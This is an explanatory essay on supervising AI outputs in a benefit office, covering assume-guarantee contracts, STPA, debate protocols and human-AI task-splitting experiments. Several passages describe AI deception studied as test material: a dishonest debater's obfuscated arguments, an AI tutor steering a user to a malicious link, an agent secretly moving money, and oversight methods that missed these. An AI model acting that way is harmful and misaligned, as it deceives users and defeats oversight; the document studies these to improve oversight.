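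Reviewers may not catch the same share of faulty drafts from every AI system. In a hypothetical example, two systems each write 1,000 legal drafts. The better system produces 20 faulty drafts, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 10. The worse one produces 180, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 170. The overall catch rate is 90% (180 of 200), which would predict that only two of the better system's faulty drafts get through. Ten actually do, the same number as from the worse system, so the better system has no advantage after review.

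### Nothing important has changed since the test

The office tested a particular version of a model with a particular prompt, document reader and set of instructions for officers, so it should agree in advance which changes to any of these will trigger a new test. It should also keep the absolute error rates from each test, because a comparison between versions can mislead by showing no change when the old and new models misread the same ten files.

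The mix of cases can shift even if the technology stays the same. In a constructed example, Reynolds has lawyers review an application's memos on two questions in employment law. After review, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses is defective, compared with 18 of 200 on notice periods. If requests are split equally, the overall defect rate is 4.75%. If nine in ten concern termination clauses, it is 1.35%, and if nine in ten concern notice periods, it is 8.15%. So an office that tested mostly arthritis claims has learned little about what error rate to expect when more people start to claim for depression. It needs a separate error rate for each type of claim, and enough test cases of each type to estimate it.

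### Writing the assumptions down

Software engineers can handle such conditions more exactly with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which gives each component of a system a *contract*. The contract states what the component is assumed to receive and what it is guaranteed to do in that case. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) uses these pairs of assumptions and guarantees to describe how components are expected to behave.

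*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds under a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay, and the guarantee is that the agent never pays more than the authorised limit. If the service sends the wrong limit and the agent pays too much, the agent has not broken its contract, because the guarantee only has to hold when the assumption is true.

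To join two components, an engineer has to show that the guarantee of the earlier one is enough to satisfy the assumption of the later one:

G₁ ⇒ A₂.

Once she has shown this at every hand-off, she can verify each component separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole system.

In the benefit office, the timeline's contract might assume a list of every dated event in the file that concerns washing, dressing or cooking, and guarantee the right events in the right order, with any gaps marked. The extraction doesn't guarantee such a list. It produced complete and correct lists for 97% of closed files, so the timeline's test score doesn't apply to the other 3%. The office can improve the extraction until it meets the assumption, or weaken the assumption to "a list that may lack some events" and test the timeline again on such lists. The officer also needs a contract, with assumptions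 such as having page references and enough time.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, adapt the method to AI agents, whose guarantees hold only with some probability. For three stages, the probability that all the guarantees hold is

P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂).

Tests with correct inputs estimate the conditional terms. Plain averages from daily use do not.

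Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot instructed to visit three rooms. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules, another checks the state of the building, and a third controls the robot's movements. A clinical procedure has closed one of the rooms. No check on the written plan could have revealed this, because the information became available only later. They therefore argue that safety checks have to be split across stages. They leave open how to estimate the probabilities when an agent's runs are not independent, and what to do when conditions drift from those under which the guarantees were established.

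### When every part works and the whole fails

A contract only helps with assumptions that somebody wrote down, and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that many modern accidents come from unwritten ones. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but it wasn't in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. Although no component had failed, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

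People can be part of such an interaction. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

According to Leveson and Thomas, examining parts separately and combining the results works only if four assumptions hold: the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst can examine interactions two at a time. All four could easily fail in a benefit office. One bad scan can cause errors in two outputs. An officer who used to read the file may start reading the summary instead. Past decisions made with the AI's help may become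 the reference answers for its next test. And some mistakes are visible only when several outputs are compared.

A claim might go wrong even when the AI performs every sub-task to specification. For example, a clinic's software might copy old text into each new letter, so that five letters over two years all contain the phrase "dresses unaided", which was true when a doctor first typed it. The AI correctly extracts the phrase five times, and the timeline shows five entries with the correct dates. The contradiction list is empty because the letters are consistent. The summary accurately reports five records of the claimant dressing herself, and the officer takes these as five separate observations when there was only one.

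The office's contracts left out the assumption that each letter records a fresh observation, and one could say the same about the lander, but such assumptions are hard to think of beforehand. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the loss to be avoided, here a wrongly refused benefit, and works back through everything that could cause it, including correct actions at the wrong moment. For human operators, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts look for missing or delayed feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and faulty procedures. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt STPA to AI for the reason Leveson gives, that current analyses examine data or models in isolation.

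Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, because they developed and promote the method and cite presentations at their own workshops for details. Their examples are still convincing, and they show that we can't infer that decisions are safe merely because every part passed its test.

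The work can still be split. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors that don't interact, limited and controlled the hand-offs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. A benefit office has more time to correct mistakes, since a claim can usually wait a day while somebody rereads the file. It loses this advantage if it sets officers' targets so high that nobody rereads files.

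### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the cases so far, a careful officer with enough time could check any step and see whether it was right. For some arguments, even that isn't enough. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after experiments with *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One debater defends an answer and splits it into smaller claims. An opponent picks a claim to challenge, the defender splits that one, and so on until the disagreement is small enough for a human judge to settle. In these experiments, the debaters were people arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct what Barnes and Christiano called an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the mistake.

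*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. If a huge number is the product of two large primes, a quick test can prove that it is not prime, but finding its factors is beyond any practical computation. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the claims about intervals is false, but she would have to find a factor to say which.

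Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks five steps has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, every step she checks is right, as it would be in an honest argument, so she can't tell the two apart.

A fluent summary might make a wrong conclusion hard to refute, even though nobody in the benefit office is trying to win a debate. An officer might read that a claimant's grip improved in May, her doctor reduced a drug in June and she stopped attending physiotherapy in July, so by August she was probably dressing herself on most days. An officer who has spoken to the claimant may be sure that this conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which step is mistaken.

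Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with *prover-estimator debate*, which changes the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims as before. The opponent, now an estimator called Bob, only has to give a probability that each sub-claim is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of his error, and the amount depends on how large the error is. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

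Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among q sub-claims, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 1/q and she gains almost nothing. If she does the same one level down, he is off by at most 1/q². An honest Alice who knows the answers can choose the claim Bob is most wrong about and gain from his error.

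Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions (they corrected an error in the main theorem in a later version). Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim in her own argument. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per step, so each step must have few sub-claims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

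The most restrictive condition is *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. The majority is lost if the answers for a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, the answer for each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong answer about a randomly chosen supporting study is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ = 50.

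The protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish correct fragile arguments from false ones. Honest people sometimes have only a fragile argument, such as a mathematical proof, which fails if any one line is wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive, or picks a sub-claim at random to examine. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she counts don't, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her with each one he checks. Eleven checks give him more than a 95% chance. If she says 50 of 99, he may have to check all 50. With d levels of splitting, his chance of catching her in one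 debate is at least 1/ρ^d. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judges only to answer questions. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

Both protocols also assume that the answers to the sub-claims are combined by a rule, fixed at the start, that yields the right conclusion whenever those answers are right. The benefit officer uses her overall judgment instead, so neither theorem covers her decision.

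Stability is still a useful guide to how much the officer should check. If thirty records show that the claimant needs help with dressing, the decision would stay the same even if several were wrong, so checking a sample is enough. If the claimant only just meets the three-month rule, and one hospital letter is the only evidence of when the need began, the officer has to read that letter.

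## Experiments that divide a task between AI and people

Debate is one of several methods that researchers proposed around 2018 for supervising an AI on work too big for one person to judge. Another was to have the person split the work and let the AI help with the pieces. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. It would take about ten years to find out how a design had worked, so a person could instead ask several copies of an AI to compare the designs' usefulness and costs and to look for risks, then weigh the answers herself. The AI learns to imitate the verdict she reached with its help, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept, so the AI has to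 learn these from her as well.

The experiments were much simpler than this. Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and a short program did the splitting and combining in place of a person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But the researchers had programmed in a suitable way to split each puzzle, and they said the results don't show whether people can split real tasks. For training, the answers to the sub-questions also only have to help a bit, while a benefit office that gives its officers five outputs in place of a 180-page file needs decisions at least as good as the ones it made before.

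### One judge for each step

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment that divided a task among people, without AI. It tested whether people who each see only a small piece of a problem can solve it together, an approach called *factored cognition*. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee built a short argument for the claim, whether true or false, from sub-claims and quotations, and a colleague picked quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

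Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these arguments. The procedure judged 69% of the claims correctly when judges saw the full arguments, compared with 55% when they saw only the claims. However, Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and accuracy with the full arguments fell to 55% under one of the other settings it reported. At the best setting, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. This imbalance was partly deliberate, because Ought cared most about keeping false claims out.

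At a more lenient setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but nothing connected his excitement to the politics. He was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice the missing connection, and the person writing the rebuttal could answer only with quotations, which made it hard to point out.

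Some true claims failed because the evidence was too spread out. In one review, a long paragraph describing scenes from a film made it clear as a whole that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence contained much about its quality.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI split the task of summarising entire novels into smaller ones. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of about 600 tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The average book had about 200 passages. People rated the summaries at each stage, which took minutes, whereas reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours.

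To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular new books in full and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. They also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any individual sub-task, which is direct evidence that sub-task scores can overstate the quality of a finished product.

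This is partly because, at every stage after the first, raters compared a summary with the summaries it drew on rather than with the book, so a summary could score well by faithfully repeating a mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have helped.

Other mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The full chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also worried that the method would miss themes that build up slowly. If a character's resentment shows only in small details, each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter summary, and the final summary will then lack one of the book's main themes.

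GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so a book no longer has to be split to fit the input limit. The main reason to split a task now is so that people can check the work. Much of the later research has still given every step to language models, as in Reppert and colleagues' placebo task and the million-step puzzle.

### Sending only the doubtful sub-tasks to people

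*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes an attempt to give people the sub-tasks that are hard for an AI. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including fact searches, reading comprehension, graduate-level science, and conversations in which an AI may be deceiving its user. More than 420 people recruited online, most without expertise in the subjects, answered the questions unaided. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its final one.

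On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. These figures leave out one set of factual questions that was too easy for the model. A method that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that the study had almost no statistical power to detect. The people were right and the model wrong on 85 questions, so in principle the gain could have been larger. But the model was usually confident on those questions, and the method passed only nine of them to people.

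The researchers then tried splitting up the 191 questions where the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini broke each question into sub-tasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A person had to answer any sub-task rated below 0.8 and could override the model's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, a question had about nine sub-tasks, of which fewer than two went to people. The model therefore split the questions and combined the answers, two jobs that a benefit office would do itself.

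The results below are for the 122 questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, with people's answers combined by majority vote.

| Type of question | Number | Unaided people right | Right after splitting | AI alone right | Change from unaided people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact searches (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | +10 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 |
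| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +18.2 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −41.7 |
| Deceptive tutors (Hidden Agenda) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −57.1 |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −16.7 |
| Persuasion towards false beliefs (Web of Lies) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −100 |
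| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | −5.7 |

Splitting made the answers worse overall. The researchers write in their introduction that it improved people's accuracy, but this is true only when an additional rule chooses, for each question, between the result of splitting and the model's own answer. The introduction also lists the effect on deception questions as "+0pp", or no change, but the detailed results show a large fall in accuracy, to 0%.

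Without the 17 deception questions, splitting does slightly better, with 36 of 105 right compared with 34 for unaided people and 32 for the AI. Most of the differences between question types could easily be luck, because there are so few questions of each type. If splitting made no difference on the story questions, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would still occur about 29% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. For the science questions, the figure is about 7%. Only the sharp drop on deception questions is clearly more than chance, with a figure of about one in a thousand for the three sets together.

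People also contributed little to the gain on stories. Only 0.5% of the sub-tasks for those questions went to a person, and the final score was the same as the model's own. Unaided participants had to read a full-length story, so the 25-point gain mostly reflects the difference between the model and people tired from reading.

Fact searches are the best case for dividing the work. Answering these questions requires several linked facts, such as the year of an event and then the politician who took up a post that year. People answered almost half of the sub-tasks and could look up each fact separately. The combined answers beat both unaided people and the AI, but only by a few questions. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam were similar. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, and splitting the question seems to have given people something concrete to look up.

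The science questions mostly required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, for example reading a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. The only success was a chemical synthesis with a natural order of steps. On some of the other questions, GPT-5-mini answered every sub-task with a confidence of at least 0.9, sent none to people and still got the final answer wrong. The fall from six right answers to one may overstate the damage, because the correct option was always listed first, which could have helped unaided people who tended to pick the first option.

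### How the question about deception disappeared

In the deception questions, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The problem arose when the task was split, before anyone answered a sub-task. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten sub-tasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 sub-tasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. No sub-task in either case covered whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

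The split for one of the persuasion conversations was a little better. It included a check of the false claim the assistant was promoting, and the model sent people two sub-tasks about sources and possible motives. But even there, nobody had to say whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Getting all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong is odd. About a third of the conversations in the full set were honest, so the 17 probably included a few, and a system that always answered "not suspicious" would have been right on those. Perhaps many of the final answers didn't address the question. Whatever the reason, this is an extreme failure of coverage, because even a perfect score on every gardening sub-task would have had no value.

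It was also a missed opportunity, because deception questions made up 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right in the main comparison, but less than a fifth of the test set. In the tutoring conversations, people tended to notice social manipulation, such as steering a chat towards somebody's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. On deception questions, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did not indicate when it needed help.

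The researchers suggest telling the model what kind of question it is splitting, so that it checks whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits the assistant's stated purpose. They would also require every split to include the step that settles the answer. Another option is to skip the split and show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not yet tested any of these.

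It is unclear how independently the participants were thinking. According to the descriptions of the method and the screen, people saw the AI's proposed answers to the sub-tasks. In discussing the results, however, the researchers write that people answered without seeing them, and they use this to explain why they found no sign of over-reliance when the task was split. The description of the screen is more detailed than that later remark, so participants probably did see the AI's answers, in which case the explanation fails.

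The evidence against over-reliance is weak. In a separate part of the study, people who saw the AI's two most likely final answers improved mainly on questions that the AI got right, which the researchers took as a sign of over-reliance. Splitting the task did not produce this pattern. But 14 of the 46 questions that the AI alone got right were about deception, and splitting the task produced wrong answers to all 14. These errors would have hidden the pattern even if people had accepted the AI's answers everywhere else.

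Only 59 people took part in the splitting condition, and the study used one small model and one way of splitting the task. Experts might do much better on the science questions, but they couldn't have fixed the gardening conversation by answering its sub-tasks well.

### Working through a claim step by step

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the case of the benefit office, in which people combined the results of the sub-tasks themselves. The 233 online participants used documents from Wikipedia to judge whether ten factual claims were true. Each claim consisted of three smaller facts. One claim, for example, said that a trade agreement is a treaty, that it extends world trade rules to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. An AI system built from older language models had split the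 claims into parts and checked each part, and its final advice was right on seven of the ten claims.

All participants first judged a claim themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. They worked in four groups of roughly equal size:

- The *one-step* group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the AI's final advice.
- The *steps shown* group also judged the claim as a whole, but then saw the AI's answer on each of the three facts as well as its final advice.
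- The *step-by-step* group judged each of the three facts before seeing the AI's answers and advice.
- The *step-by-step with ratings* group did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

| Group | Accuracy on all ten claims | On the seven with right advice | On the three with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Steps shown | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Step-by-step | 66% | 80% | 34% |
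| Step-by-step with ratings | 62% | 74% | 32% |

The simplest arrangement did best, and it was the only one that matched the AI's own 70%. He and colleagues conclude that working step by step can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but the evidence is thin. Compared with the one-step group, the step-by-step group did better on two of the three claims with wrong advice and worse on the third, and the averages are practically equal. The step-by-step group did clearly better on those claims than the group that saw the AI's steps without first working through them. That group agreed with the AI more often than any other, so seeing its reasoning seems to have made people more trusting. If a benefit office shows officers the AI's intermediate findings as a safeguard, it could also make them more trusting.

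The step-by-step group's lower overall accuracy came mainly from the true claims. It averaged 63% on the five true claims, compared with 75% for the one-step group, but was slightly more accurate on the five false claims, at 69% to 66%. The biggest gap was on a true claim about a Wampanoag chief's naval service in the Second World War. The documents didn't contain enough to confirm one of the three facts. About 80% of the one-step group accepted the claim anyway, but only half of the step-by-step group did.

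Ought's procedure also rejected most true claims, but it applied a strict rule, whereas He and colleagues' participants could weigh the facts as they liked. Ten claims are too few to establish a general tendency. Still, it makes sense that people who have to confirm every part of a claim get stuck on the part with the weakest evidence. In a benefit office, this could mean more refusals for people with incomplete records, even if officers judge each finding reasonably.

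He and colleagues divided the two step-by-step groups into halves by how accurately participants judged the individual facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, and the less accurate half got 58%. The two halves were about equally good at resisting wrong advice, but the less accurate half more often rejected correct advice. People who make a mistake on one step and then see the AI disagree may doubt the AI instead of themselves. Such mistakes were common. Participants judged 73% of the individual facts correctly on average, and if their errors were independent, they would have got all three facts right on only about 39% of the claims.

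This comparison can't show that better work on the steps caused the better decisions, because careful people probably do both well. Participants who had to rate every document, a requirement meant to make them more careful, reported a higher mental load than the other groups and were the least accurate.

He and colleagues also made splitting easy. They used only claims that the AI had split correctly, and the three facts in each claim were largely independent. Real files are rarely this easy to split. But most participants were not experienced fact-checkers, and trained officers who do this every day may handle the steps better.

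### Which tasks split well

Work seems to split well when someone can answer each sub-question without seeing the rest and it is obvious how the answers fit together. Chained fact searches are the clearest example, and much of a benefit claim is similar. Someone can find the date of a diagnosis on page 41 without reading what a physiotherapist wrote on page 112, and the claim date determines which version of the rules applies.

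Splitting a task is riskier when the meaning of a passage depends on its context, as with the request for a dance. A note that the warehouse worker "managed well today" could be a sign of recovery or come from a doctor who has only seen her on bad days. An office can reduce this risk by letting whoever does or checks a sub-task look at the surrounding pages. That takes time, but far less than reading the whole file for every sub-task.

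Context helps less when the evidence is many faint signs or a gap in the file. A claimant's condition may have worsened gradually over two years of appointments without any single letter recording the decline. Or nobody may have asked her about cooking, in which case the AI will correctly report that the file contains no evidence of a problem. An officer needs to see enough of the file to notice either. Expert judgments that involve several constraints at once also seem to divide poorly into sub-tasks, though the evidence for this comes from just a dozen science questions answered by lay people.

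Finally, some questions are about the whole file, such as whether the claimant's account is believable or whether someone has tampered with the records. A list of sub-tasks based on the file's contents can easily omit these questions, as happened with the gardening conversation. The office should either add them to the list or explicitly leave them to the officer.

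## Studies of how people combine separate findings into a decision

An officer who answers the questions about the whole file still has to combine her answers with the AI's five outputs to reach a decision. Psychologists were testing how well people combine findings in this way long before language models existed. They mostly compared experts with simple formulas, and the experts seldom did better.

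### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts with formulas in decisions such as whether to release a prisoner on parole or keep a depressed patient in hospital. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl framed the comparison narrowly. The expert and the formula get the same information, which can be anything from test scores to interview notes. They choose among a few possible answers, and somebody later counts how often each was right. The two therefore differ only in how they combine the information, the expert by overall judgment and the formula by rule.

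The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist working with the Illinois Parole Board, scored prisoners on 21 facts, such as whether a man had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared predictions based on a cut-off of ten points with those of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86% for the cut-off. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the cut-off. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the cut-off gave a prediction for every man.

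*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting human health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of the 136 comparisons, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the expert was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. So an organisation that switches to a formula has about an even chance of gaining little or no accuracy, but it rarely loses much.

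Hiring and university admissions are closer to the benefit office's problem, because assessors there also have to weigh separate findings about one person. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) collected 25 samples from 17 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. As far as possible, the experts and the formula used the same information, and where they didn't, the experts had more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

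| What they predicted | Formula | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large, but even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation between employees unexplained. A formula also tends to predict better for the people it was fitted to than for new people. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though judgment did not predict any of the five better than the formula did. Individual studies also varied, and in one with 38 students, faculty ratings predicted results much better than the formula did (0.74 against 0.54).

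Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. The benefit office plans to have an AI collect the information and a person combine it, which leaves the person with the task people do less well.

### Why formulas do well

Inconsistency explains much of why people combine findings less accurately than formulas do. An assessor might give a lot of weight to work history for one candidate and hardly any for the next. This would be fine if she had good reasons, but on average such changes make predictions worse. Researchers have shown this by working out the average weights behind an expert's past judgments and applying them mechanically to new cases. The resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert, even though its weights come entirely from her own judgments.

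Suppose that 100 claims have exactly the same findings in all five outputs, and that a careful panel with the full files would grant 70 of them. Nothing in the outputs distinguishes the 70 from the 30, so anyone working from the outputs alone does best by granting all 100, which gets 70 right. An officer who grants 70 and refuses 30 because they struck her differently that day can expect to get

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

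right. She grants the correct proportion of claims and still does worse than a formula.

Recht argues on these grounds that formulas win almost by definition. If everyone agrees to fix the data and score predictions by their average, and the future resembles the past, the best method is to look up what happened most often in similar cases. He calls this *metrical determinism* because the scoring rule determines which method is best. The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the data being fixed, and an officer who opens the files can learn something that separates the 70 from the 30.

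### When splitting a question helps

In those studies the separate findings already existed, but other experiments tested whether people should split a question into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business school students for numbers such as the pounds of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969. Half the students estimated the total directly. The others estimated the population, the share of people who smoked, how much each smoker used and so on, and the total was calculated from their estimates.

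Armstrong and colleagues measured errors as ratios, so an estimate ten times too high or too low scored 10. In the first group of students, the median error on the tobacco question was 103 when they estimated the answer directly and 2.1 when they split the question into parts. Splitting made almost no difference on the number of American families, which most students could guess fairly well. Splitting did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly.

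MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a question can increase error, although earlier results had made it look nearly free of risk. They first reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. On six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about widely, splitting had cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, it had raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

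They then ran their own experiment, with 280 people and ten questions. Splitting helped on five of the six questions with very large answers, although two of those gains could easily have been due to chance. For the number of car accidents in a year, it reduced the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But it hurt on three of the four other questions. It did worst on the number of Argentines who emigrated to the United States each year, raising the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

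MacGregor and Armstrong explain the failures with three conditions for splitting an estimate into parts. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and errors in the parts should not tend to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. On the Argentine question, people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so splitting it only gave them more chances to make errors.

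Splitting a question into parts can help people judge probabilities as well as estimate very large numbers. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by judging component probabilities that a formula then merged. The merged answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The formula averaged out some of the random error and moderated answers that were too extreme. However, the technical report *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that "dogmatic decompositions" can produce worse conclusions than unaided judgment if they make a simple problem complicated.

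The problem also has to be split well. *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) found that people can learn to split problems themselves, but that one wrong fact in a part can seriously distort the result.

Splitting a question may help a benefit officer less than it helps someone estimating a number in the millions, because she may be able to judge fairly well from the file whether a woman needs help on most days. A formula combined the separate answers in all these experiments, so the results probably overstate how well splitting would work in an office where a person combines them.

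### Scoring first and judging last

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed a compromise between formulas and overall judgment called the *mediating assessments protocol*. It mainly aims to reduce noise, the random variation that leads two people, or one person on two days, to judge the same case differently. The steps below apply the summary in *Mediating Assessments Protocol* to the warehouse worker's claim.

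1. The office decides in advance which aspects of a claim to assess. These might be washing, dressing, cooking and how long the claimant has needed help.
2. A different person assesses each aspect, so that a strong impression of one doesn't colour the others.
3. Each assessor starts, where possible, from how similar cases usually turn out. She then places the claimant relative to other claimants, since people are better at comparing than at using an absolute scale, and states how confident she is.
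4. The people responsible for the decision go through the assessments one at a time.
5. Only then does anyone form an overall view. Intuition is allowed at this point, and the final decision does not have to follow from adding up the scores.

In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman described putting off intuition as one of the protocol's main aims.

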